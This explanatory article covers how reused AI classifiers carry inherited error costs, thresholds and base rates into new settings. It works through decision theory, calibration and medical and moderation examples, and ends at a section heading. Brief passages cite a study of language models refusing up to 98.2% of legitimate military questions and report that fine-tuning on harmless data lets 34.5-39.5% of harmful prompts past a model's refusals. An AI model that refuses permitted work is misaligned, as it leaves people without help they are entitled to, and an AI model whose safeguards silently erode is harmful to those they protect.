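# How reused AI components carry over old error costs, thresholds and base rates

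## What a reused model carries with it

Many AI systems make yes-or-no decisions. A hospital program warns a doctor that a patient may be developing sepsis, a moderation filter hides a post, or a chatbot declines a request. Each system can act when it should not or fail to act when it should, and its builders can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does in a given setting and how often the thing being detected occurs there. Builders choose a balance for the use they have in mind, and it usually stays with the model when somebody else uses it elsewhere, often without anyone having written it down. An inherited cost asymmetry is a weighting of the two mistakes that someone set for one use and that still governs decisions in another. It occurs in medicine, content moderation and weapons, where the familiar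 example is the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### A smoke alarm moves to the kitchen

A household smoke alarm is a very simple classifier. Its sensor produces a reading that rises with the amount of particles in the air. This reading is a score, the number a model gives a case before any decision. The alarm sounds once the score reaches a fixed level, called the decision threshold. Sounding for burnt toast is a false positive, and staying silent during a fire is a false negative. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm detect more fires but also sound more often for burnt toast.

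A smoke alarm designed for a bedroom is meant to protect people who are asleep. A missed fire may kill them and a false alarm spoils a night, so the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive, is very high. If each time particles reach the sensor counts as one case, the base rate (prevalence, in medicine) is the share of cases that are real fires. It may be fairly high in a bedroom, because harmless particles seldom drift in. If the owner moves the same alarm to the kitchen, the base rate falls sharply, because nearly all the particles there come from cooking. The cost ratio also falls, because the cook is awake and standing next to the stove. The alarm keeps going off falsely until somebody removes the battery.

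In *Smoke Alarms*, a pilot study for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Lee and Pineda (2010) put alarms in nine homes for about a month each, disconnected the horns and logged every activation. Alarms with two types of sensor activated in 11.3% of cooking events at 5 feet from the cooker and in 1.1% at 20 feet. No dangerous fire broke out, so every activation was false. The homes belonged to Commission staff and their acquaintances, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other kitchens. Earlier surveys that Lee and Pineda cite suggest that people have disabled as many as a fifth of American home alarms, most often because of cooking. Part of the harm of a false alarm in the kitchen is therefore that it can lead people to disable the alarm, which then can't warn them of a later fire.

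At any threshold the alarm has a true-positive rate, the share of fires that set it off, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that do. The pair is its operating point. What the household notices is a different quantity, the share of soundings that mean a fire, or positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate π as well as on the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

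$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If half of all cases are positive, 89% of its flags are correct, but fewer than 1% of the same classifier's flags are correct if only one case in a thousand is positive.

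A smoke alarm does worse in a real kitchen than the formula predicts, because harmless cases there look more like fires, which also raises the false-positive rate. "Cooking is almost a fire", the engineer Amy Mensch says in *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, an article from NIST, the US standards institute. The usual advice is to move the alarm, ideally 20 feet from the cooking area. ULSE, which maintains the American manufacturing standard for smoke alarms, cites a fire code that rules out most positions within 10 feet of a fixed cooker. Neither piece of guidance includes adjusting the threshold, which is set inside a sealed box.

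Suppose the alarm also displayed a probability of fire. It would be well calibrated if about 30 in every 100 readings of 30% turned out to be fires. A display that was well calibrated in the bedroom would read far too high in the kitchen. Local recalibration corrects this by resetting the threshold or the score scale with data from the place where the alarm is used.

### Good ranking, bad decisions

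Researchers most often report a classifier's AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. It doesn't depend on the base rate, error costs or the choice of a particular threshold.

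Inherited error costs cause a different problem from the more familiar loss of accuracy in a new setting, where the new cases differ from the training cases, the model ranks them less well, and the AUC falls. A model with an inherited threshold may rank cases as well as before and still produce bad decisions. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example from a test set of only 61 people. All five of its models for chronic kidney disease reached an AUC of 1.00, yet one, a logistic regression, flagged 14 of the 23 people without the disease. It had ranked every patient above every healthy person, but its threshold was too low. This model had not been moved to a new setting, and the dataset is too easy to reveal much about kidney disease, but the result shows that a model can rank cases perfectly and still misclassify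 many of them.

Baygin and colleagues also applied five thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 constructed cases, a tenth of them positive. They chose each threshold by a different rule on separate data and counted a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. In the last column below, the same misses and false alarms count equally.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Cost per 1,000 cases, ratio 20 | Cost per 1,000 cases, ratio 1 |
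|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software default | 0.500 | 82% | 6.0% | 414.0 | 72.0 |
| Largest gap between the two rates | 0.415 | 89% | 9.8% | 308.0 | 99.0 |
| Highest F1 (a blend of PPV and true-positive rate) | 0.568 | 78% | 3.7% | 473.5 | 55.5 |
| True-positive rate of at least 95% | 0.280 | 95% | 19.3% | 274.0 | 179.0 |
| Lowest cost at ratio 20 | 0.353 | 92% | 13.3% | 279.5 | 127.5 |

The AUC is the same in every row because the scores are the same. Of the five thresholds, 0.280 has the lowest cost when misses are weighted heavily, but when both errors have equal weight, its cost is more than three times that of the best alternative. A buyer who saw only the AUC could not distinguish these systems. The next section derives the rule that links the best threshold to the cost ratio.

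*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same complaint about AUC in medicine, that it ignores calibration and cannot account for unequal error costs. Checking calibration would at least reveal when a model's scores no longer match how often outcomes occur, but fewer researchers report calibration than ranking. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites an older review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of ranking and 36% with a measure of calibration.

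### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the general worry in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Among five traps for people who build machine learning systems with social aims, they describe the portability trap, which is failing to understand that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to how computer scientists are trained. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and machine learning sorts problems by type of task, so predicting reoffending, loan default and bad hires all look like one problem with one set of tools. They argue that even moving a system from one court district to another can make it unsuitable.

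Selbst and colleagues write about fairness, and they offer an argument with examples, not measurements. They object that engineers' methods for adapting a model to new data treat a new context as merely a change in the statistics of features and labels. This objection bears directly on thresholds, because the cost ratio is not such a statistic. A hospital can count its sepsis cases and correct for a different base rate, but someone has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a needless alert. In their hiring example, a résumé screen that wrongly rejects a candidate ends that person's chances, while one that wrongly passes a candidate makes a little extra work for the employer. In criminal justice, they worry most about the false positive, which keeps a person locked up.

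*Should attention be all we need?* (2022) adds a reason to expect more of this. As the field settles on fewer, more general models, it becomes more tempting to skip the domain experts who could have recognised a wrong output.

### Where a cost judgement can sit

A reused model can carry over the default threshold that ships with its software. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that a case counts as positive by default when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. The guide calls such fixed cut-offs "most certainly not ideal for most use cases", and the library supplies tools for changing them. In the guide's insurance example, the tuned threshold ends up near 0.02. Later users can therefore see the threshold and change it, but by default the tuning tool weighs the error rates on positives and negatives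 equally.

Commercial services may disclose less about their thresholds. OpenAI offers developers a guardrail classifier, a model that screens the inputs or outputs of another AI system for harmful content. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus a true-or-false flag, but the documentation doesn't give the threshold for the flag. Developers can ignore the flag and set their own thresholds on the scores. They then have to keep checking those thresholds, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that custom policies may need recalibration.

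A judgement made during training is harder to find. When positives are rare, many developers rebalance the data by duplicating positive cases, discarding negative ones or synthesising new positives. Others apply class weights, which make errors on the rare class count for more during training. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review centred on a popular synthesising method, explains that a model trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate for the population, so its probabilities for the rare class come out too high. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. In one, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, and rebalancing trained the model as though half did. Across the ten, the AUC changed by 0.01 or less, while the risk estimates became clearly less accurate.

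Someone who receives only the finished model cannot see that this happened. Local data will reveal the inflated scores, and moving the threshold can compensate for them, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* also reports simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the damage. This matters to a clinic because, as *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* points out, staff may want to choose a threshold that matches the error costs in their own context, and for that they need accurate probabilities.

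Labelling rules determine what counts as a positive. OpenAI defines violence as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and its documentation includes a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8. Flagging that frame would be correct for a children's game but a false positive for a film archive. If the archive raised its threshold enough to let the frame through, it would also let through everything else with the same score. Users can read the definitions and ignore a whole category, but they cannot redefine one. Builders may not have thought hard about the labels, since Selbst and colleagues note that such choices are often made implicitly, based on what data was available.

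The mix of training cases can have the same effect as rebalancing, even if nobody chose it deliberately. For example, a model from a specialist clinic was trained mostly on data from sick people. Outsiders often cannot inspect the mix used to train a large pre-trained model and can only estimate it from how the model behaves.

Language models usually don't give users a score for a refusal, but refusal training, in which developers teach a model which requests to turn down, still fixes an operating point. Refusing a legitimate request is a false positive, and answering a harmful one is a false negative. The model's default operating point is how it behaves when nobody has specified the costs of these errors. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 public models and 3 military ones on questions from veterans of the US Army and special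 forces. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. The researchers regard the questions as legitimate and want military models that refuse nothing, so the figure reflects their view of the costs, and a company serving the general public could defend many of the same refusals. A later user can measure the refusal rate by asking the model questions, but changing it generally takes further training.

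The system prompt, text that a developer places before every conversation, can express a cost ratio in ordinary words, such as an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Whoever controls the prompt can quickly read and edit it, but customers of the finished product generally cannot. A team that copies the prompt from an earlier project may not realise that the instruction works as a threshold.

### Three routes into a new setting

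Redeployment means putting an existing model to a new use. The simplest way is to install it unchanged, which keeps its threshold, score scale, labels and the mix of cases it was trained on. This makes the problem more manageable, because local recalibration can correct the threshold and scale, and whatever the new user learns about the original settings still applies.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new data, is harder to reason about. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases of pre-trained models tend to survive fine-tuning, even when the new data do not contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) also found that models can inherit such biases, but that curating the new data corrects them relatively easily, with little loss of performance. Developers can therefore correct inherited biases if they know which ones to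 address.

That proviso is hard to meet when the original frequencies are unknown. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared three image models that differ mainly in their pre-training data. On a set of scene photographs, their accuracy on individual classes differed by 10 to 12 percentage points on average. After light fine-tuning, which leaves most of the original model frozen, a gap of about 3 points remained. A standard correction for class frequencies addressed the imbalance in the new data but not the one from pre-training. These experiments concern class frequencies and misleading associations. None measured a cost ratio, so they provide only indirect support, by analogy, for the idea that a cost ratio survives fine-tuning.

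Fine-tuning can also shift a setting that the developer meant to keep. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material, including medical exam questions, weakened a language model's refusals. After standard light fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, between 34.5% and 39.5% of harmful test prompts got through. A hospital that adapts a chatbot this way gets an operating point that neither the hospital nor the original developer chose, and the hospital has to measure the new one.

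The last route is wrapping, in which a developer builds software around an unchanged model. The wrapper determines how much of the original judgement the developer can still adjust. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, an instruction page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, offers a simple version that uses OpenAI's own flag and a detailed one that checks each category with custom logic. OpenAI's *Moderation* page for its own guardrails tool gives an example configuration in which the developer lists the categories to check but enters no threshold. Each such layer makes it easier for a developer to adopt someone else's threshold without seeing a score.

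Developers who do look at the scores have trouble using them. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant wants to stop blocking harmless pictures of skulls and short skirts and asks how to choose a threshold. Another suggests that OpenAI return its own flag threshold with every result.

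## What decision theory says about moving a threshold

Decision theory has a rule, derived in a few lines, for calculating the best threshold from the cost ratio and the base rate. The same rule can be used to calculate the expected loss from leaving a threshold unchanged.

### The cost of acting and the cost of holding back

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Acting on it is a mistake only if it is negative, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is at least as good as holding back when

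$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

where R = C_FN/C_FP is the cost ratio. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.10. A threshold of 0.5, the usual software default, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

The rule holds only if p is a calibrated probability. In Baygin and colleagues' constructed data, the lowest-cost threshold found at a cost ratio of 20 was 0.353, whereas the rule gives 1/21, or about 0.048. The scores were evidently far from calibrated.

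Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the rule in 1975, before computer scientists had it, as a guide to treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Pauker and Kassirer's sequel, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a diagnostic test and so has two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats straight away above the upper one and orders the test in between. With automated alerts, too, the cost of a false positive depends on what a flag sets off, so a new user can change the cost ratio without changing the model. A mistaken flag does little harm if it leads to a blood test, but the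 same flag may do a lot if it triggers a prescription.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for machine learning. It allows costs for correct decisions as well as for errors, which makes four costs in all, and shows that the decision depends on them only through one number, the threshold.

The best threshold can vary from case to case, even in one setting. In Elkan's example of card fraud, a bank that refuses a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was genuine. A bank that approves the payment earns 2% of the amount if it was genuine and loses the full amount if it was fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud reaches 23%, and a $5,000 payment once it reaches 2.3%. Costs also depend on whose values are used to set them. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients deciding whether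 to stay on blood thinners after a clot, with a drug that prevents 81% of recurrences and carries a 4.8% risk of bleeding. The drug is worthwhile once the risk of recurrence exceeds 5.9% for a patient who minds a bleed as much as another clot, or 0.3% for one who thinks a clot is 22 times worse.

### One model in two settings

Writing the rule in odds separates the costs from the base rate. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular case is positive equal the odds for a case drawn at random, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more often such a case turns up among positives than among negatives. Acting is worthwhile when the resulting odds reach C_FP/C_FN, or in other words when

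$$\text{LR} \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence in the case itself. The threshold it has to exceed is the product of two factors, one set by the error costs and the other by the base rate.

Suppose a model screens for a disease at a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have it and a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1/9 × 9 = 1, which corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.10. Suppose that at this threshold the model has a sensitivity (true-positive rate) of 90% and a specificity of 90% (a false-positive rate of 10%). Among 10,000 patients, it finds 900 of the 1,000 who are ill and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 who are not, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit and a miss as 9, the model's errors total 1,800 units, compared with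 9,000 if the clinic flagged nobody.

A health service now uses the same model to screen the general population, where 0.1% of people have the disease. Assume for now that the model's scores have the same distribution among ill people, and the same distribution among healthy people, as they did at the clinic. Among 10,000 people, it finds 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flags 999 of the 9,990 who are not. The positive predictive value falls to about 0.9%. The total error cost is 1,008 units, about eleven times the 90 units from flagging nobody, although the model ranks people exactly as well as before.

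The right cutoff in the new setting is a likelihood ratio of 1/9 × 999 = 111, or about 0.925 on the clinic's score scale. If the service also decides that a false positive is 9 times worse than a miss, perhaps because every flag leads to a risky biopsy, the cutoff on that scale rises to 0.999. The table gives all four combinations, with the cost of the less serious error set to 1.

| Base rate | Worse error (9 times) | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Cutoff on the clinic's score scale | Cost per 10,000 at the old threshold | Cost per 10,000 of flagging nobody |
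|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Miss | 1 | 0.10 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 0.1% | Miss | 111 | 0.925 | 1,008 | 90 |
| 10% | False alarm | 81 | 0.90 | 8,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | False alarm | 8,991 | 0.999 | 8,992 | 10 |

The benefit of correcting the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. If the underlying evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for ill people and one for healthy people, a threshold of 0.925 finds about 3 of the 10 ill people and raises 9 false alarms. The total cost is about 73 units, which is far less than 1,008 but only slightly less than the cost of doing nothing. A model can therefore be excellent in the clinic and nearly useless for mass screening, even with the correct threshold.

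Users who receive the flag but not the score are worse off. A flag at the old threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, far below the required 111, so their best policy is to ignore every flag.

### Correcting the scores for a new base rate

Instead of moving the threshold to 0.925, the health service could correct the scores and leave the threshold at 0.10. Elkan proved the formula for doing this. If a score p was a correct probability at the old base rate π, the correct probability at a new base rate π′ is

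$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

In the example, an old score of 0.925 becomes 0.10, and an old score of 0.10 becomes 0.001. Correcting the scores flags the same people as moving the threshold, but it also shows a doctor the patient's actual risk. And it lets a statistician estimate the base rate and correct the scores, while whoever answers for the consequences sets the threshold.

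The formula assumes that positives and negatives each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, this is reasonable when the condition causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and is more common in some places. The assumption suits forecasts less well. If a model predicts heart attacks from smoking and blood pressure, a town may have more heart attacks because it has more smokers, even though each smoker's risk is the same as elsewhere. The old scores are then still correct, and applying the formula would make them wrong.

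The correction can fail when the model's error rates change along with the base rate. Suppose the clinic passes its model to a general practice where 2% of patients have the disease, and the practice sees only the flags. At the clinic, a flag meant a 50% chance of disease. The formula adjusts this to 15.5%, which is above 0.10, so the practice acts on flags. But the disease is earlier and milder in its patients, so the model detects only 60% of cases, and other complaints cause it to flag 20% of healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients there are 120 correct flags and 1,960 false ones, so a flag means a 5.8% chance of disease. Acting on the flags costs 2,680 units, while ignoring them would cost 1,800. The practice made the wrong choice even though it knew its base rate exactly, and it could have found the error only by checking its own patients' outcomes.

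The formula also needs the old base rate, and the share of positives in the training data may be the wrong figure to enter. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) applies a version for many classes and notes that the nominal training proportions need not match the base rates that the model's outputs reflect. A general-purpose model not trained on the task has no such proportions. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) study models of this kind, which return probabilities over whatever options the user lists. As a substitute, they use the model's average prediction over a sample of unlabelled cases, which they call its implicit prior. On one dataset of customer requests, the implicit prior was within about 3 percentage points of the true class frequencies for every such model, but on financial news it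 was off by 17 to 38 points. Iqbal and colleagues point out that individual scores can be wrong even when the implicit prior matches the true frequencies, so they treat the resulting correction as something to test.

### Cost ratios hidden in the scores

Builders can build a cost ratio into a model's scores and leave the threshold at a neutral-looking 0.5. Elkan shows how to make a learning method that always uses a threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were t: builders multiply the number of negative training cases by t/(1 − t). For the clinic's threshold of 0.10, the factor is 1/9, which reduces 9,000 negatives to 1,000 and leaves a balanced training set. Giving each positive case nine times the weight has the same effect in theory. Either way, the model learns odds that are nine times too high, so a patient whose real risk is 0.10 gets a score of 0.5.

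Now suppose a second hospital receives this model. Its staff also consider a miss 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so they follow the threshold rule and lower the visible threshold from 0.5 to 0.10. But a score of 0.10 from this model corresponds to a real risk of 1.2%. The new threshold applies a cost ratio that the model's scores already include, so the system behaves as if a miss were 81 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers who balance their data out of habit also choose a cost ratio by accident, which is 24 when the base rate is 4% and the threshold is 0.5.

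A user who knew how much rebalancing had inflated the odds could divide by that factor to correct them. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, developed a method for recovering probabilities from a class-weighted model and tested it on pneumonia detection. However, learning algorithms don't always respond to rebalancing as the theory predicts. The diabetes data of Andersen and colleagues, with a base rate of 4%, allow a rough check. Balancing should inflate the odds 24-fold, giving a calibration intercept (the overall error in log-odds) of about −3.2. The algorithm XGBoost came close, at −3.3 when the researchers duplicated positive cases and −3.4 when they discarded negative ones, but its intercept was only −1.8 with synthetic positives. Another system, AutoGluon, had an intercept of −1.4 with duplicated positives. Dividing the odds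 by 24 would roughly repair XGBoost trained on duplicates, but it would make AutoGluon's risk estimates far too low.

Elkan argued that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and computing the threshold afterwards. The results in Liu's *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) partly agree. Across five datasets and two methods built from many decision trees, class weights raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.058. Discarding negatives raised it to 0.186, although on the most unbalanced dataset much of the damage came from having only about 50 training cases left.

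Liu also tried the base-rate formula on models trained with synthetic positives, and it did not help. With gradient boosting, one of the two methods, the gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while recalibration on held-out labelled cases cut it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to synthetic positives looking different from real ones, which breaks the formula's assumption. This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it seems, because gradient boosting already had a gap of 0.082 without any resampling. Most of the error therefore had nothing to do with base rates, and no base-rate formula could have removed it. Under either explanation, someone who doesn't know how the scores were produced needs labelled cases from the place of use, because adjusting the threshold by formula may not be enough.

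### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that follow the setting

A threshold choice method is a rule that turns information about a setting, such as its costs, into a threshold. The term comes from *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018), a manuscript version of their journal article *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (2012). *Threshold Choice Methods* argues that nobody can say what a model's errors will cost without knowing which method its users will follow. Keeping an inherited threshold is an example of the fixed method, which ignores the setting. The score-driven method treats the score as a probability and applies the rule derived above. The rate-driven method uses only the order of the scores and flags a larger share of cases when misses are more costly.

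In the example, model A ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but model B has the better Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.33. The Brier score is the average squared gap between score and outcome, so lower is better. The table gives each model's expected loss, averaged over all possible balances between the two error costs.

| How users set the threshold | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
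|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Score-driven | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Rate-driven | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A is the worse choice in the first two rows of the table, but in the last row it gives the best result of all. It ranks cases well, but its scores are poor estimates of probability, so users who treat them as accurate probabilities or keep the default threshold lose the benefit of that ranking. A buyer who picks model A for its AUC and then installs it unchanged gets the largest of the six losses in the table.

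Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also prove that each method has a matching performance measure. For a fixed threshold, the expected loss equals the plain error rate. For the score-driven method it equals the Brier score, and for the rate-driven method it depends on the AUC. These results hold when every balance of costs is equally likely. That assumption is convenient for comparing models in general, but it describes any particular hospital poorly. At a cost ratio of 9, the basic rate-driven method would flag 90% of patients even where one person in a thousand is ill, although a variant takes the base rate into account.

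### Judging a model when the costs are uncertain

Medical researchers have a more specific tool. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, asks what a model is worth to someone who would act at a threshold probability t. Its measure is net benefit:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \text{TPR}\cdot\pi - \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor equals C_FP/C_FN and converts false positives into the same units as true positives. At the clinic, with t = 0.10, the model's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, equivalent to finding 8 ill patients in every 100 with no false alarms. In the general population, its net benefit is −0.010. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means that using the model does more harm than flagging nobody.

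A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of t, alongside the results of flagging everybody and flagging nobody. At each point on the curve, the model's threshold is also set to t. That is the right comparison for a user who will adjust the threshold, but it overstates the benefit of a system with a fixed threshold, which can have a good curve and still do harm at its only operating point. The curve also takes its base rate from the data used to draw it, so a curve from the clinic doesn't directly measure net benefit in the general population.

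Often nobody can name a single t. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose scoring models over a range of plausible cost ratios. They start from the known result that the Brier score equals a model's average error cost when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely and users always set the threshold to match their costs. Critics in medicine had objected that most of those thresholds are ones no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues therefore let the evaluator choose a lower limit a and an upper limit b and average only between them:

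$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(s))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\big]\Big)$$

Here s is the score, and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Clipping raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. This makes sense because two scores that are both above b, or both below a, lead to the same decision at every threshold under consideration.

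They tested this on the decision to prescribe tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. Published thresholds for prescribing it range from a 1.66% risk of cancer to a 3% risk. Under the threshold rule, these correspond to treating a missed cancer as 59 or 32 times as bad as a needless prescription. They compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the same model did best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary score would therefore have rejected the model best suited to this decision. By the same logic, that model would be a bad choice for a team whose threshold is 30%.

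Flores and colleagues hold the base rate fixed, while *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* fixes the cost ratio and averages over a range of base rates. The evaluator again supplies only the two limits of the range. The average gives equal weight to each doubling of the odds, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has its midpoint near 1 in 1,000. Base rates can vary widely even within one building. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* samples susceptible to a common antibiotic ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% across hospital units. If error costs were the same in every unit, the right likelihood-ratio cutoff for a model that flags resistance would differ about elevenfold between the units at the two extremes.

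Uncertainty about the base rate also means that scores must be accurate over a wider range. A model used in one setting with one cost ratio needs accurate scores only near its threshold. If the model in the worked example has to serve places with base rates from 0.1% to 10%, the right cutoff on its original scale could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.925, so its scores must be accurate throughout that range.

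### What the arithmetic leaves open

All of these results take the costs and base rates as given, so they can't establish how often organisations keep an old threshold in a setting where it does harm. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. This is some evidence about research habits, but a researcher who reports accuracy may never deploy anything, and a hospital that buys a model may set its own threshold.

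The effect of a threshold also depends on how people respond to the flags. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors often treat at probabilities quite different from the ones the threshold model prescribes, and that few use the model at the bedside. Staff who have learned to ignore a noisy alert may avoid most of the 1,008 units of cost in the worked example, or they may ignore the 9 correct flags along with the 999 false ones.

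## Experiments that move a fixed threshold to new data

Decision theory gives the expected loss from a badly placed threshold, but only experiments can show how far off a threshold is when a real model is used on new data. Researchers test this by choosing a threshold on one dataset, applying it unchanged to another and counting the errors.

A new base rate alone, as in the previous section's clinic example, changes how often a flag is correct but not the true-positive or false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate rises, either the negatives in the new data score higher or people there define "positive" differently. A new threshold can correct for a new base rate or for scores that have all moved up or down together, but not for a score that no longer ranks the right cases highest.

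### Medical images with only the base rate changed

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 public medical image tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy and photographs of the retina. They tested each network on a development set with equal numbers of every class, then on held-out images that stood in for data from a new hospital. They discarded some of the held-out images to make the most common class from 1 to 10 times as frequent as the rarest. The images within each class came from the same source throughout, so only the class frequencies changed.

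Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved away from those in the development set. For the 24 two-class tasks, the researchers also compared ways of turning scores into decisions. Cutoffs tuned on the development set performed worse than the best available cutoff once the class frequencies changed.

The networks' reported performance became unreliable too. One of the measures was F1, which combines the positive predictive value and the true-positive rate:

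$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{PPV}\cdot\text{TPR}}{\text{PPV}+\text{TPR}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either the positive predictive value or the sensitivity is low. It depends on the base rate because the positive predictive value does. The table shows this dependence for the hypothetical classifier from the first section, which finds 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives.

| Base rate | Positive predictive value | F1 | Accuracy |
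|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 | 85% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.59 | 89% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.14 | 90% |

The classifier is the same in every row, yet its F1 drops sharply while its accuracy rises slightly. In the experiments of Godau and colleagues, F1 on the development set differed from F1 on the new data by as much as 0.46. The largest gap in accuracy was 0.18 without recalibration and a surprising 0.41 with it. A large change in accuracy can mean very little, because even a useless two-class network could produce a gap of about 0.41. It would get 50% right on the balanced set, and after recalibration it could get 91% right by always naming a class that is 10 times as common as the other.

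In their remedy, the user first estimates the local frequencies, for example from medical records. The user then refits the network's score scale on the original calibration images, weighting each class by its new frequency divided by its old one. This serves the same purpose as the base-rate formula in the previous section and needs no labelled images from the new hospital. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, was not enough because it cannot shift the scores towards a particular class, so the researchers added an offset for each class. Calibration error then stayed close to zero across the whole range, even when they supplied slightly wrong frequencies.

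Godau and colleagues also recommend judging a classifier by its expected cost. An evaluator can calculate this as in the clinic example, using error rates from the development data and the base rate and costs of the new setting. Recalibrating the scores reduced expected cost by 25% on average compared with leaving them unchanged. But they counted every error as equally bad in both settings, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the cost ratio changes.

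The design also ensured that each class looked the same at the new site, which all such corrections assume. The researchers call a check on the new site's own data indispensable. Of 53 papers that had used the same image collections, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

### A monitor that changes its unit of prediction

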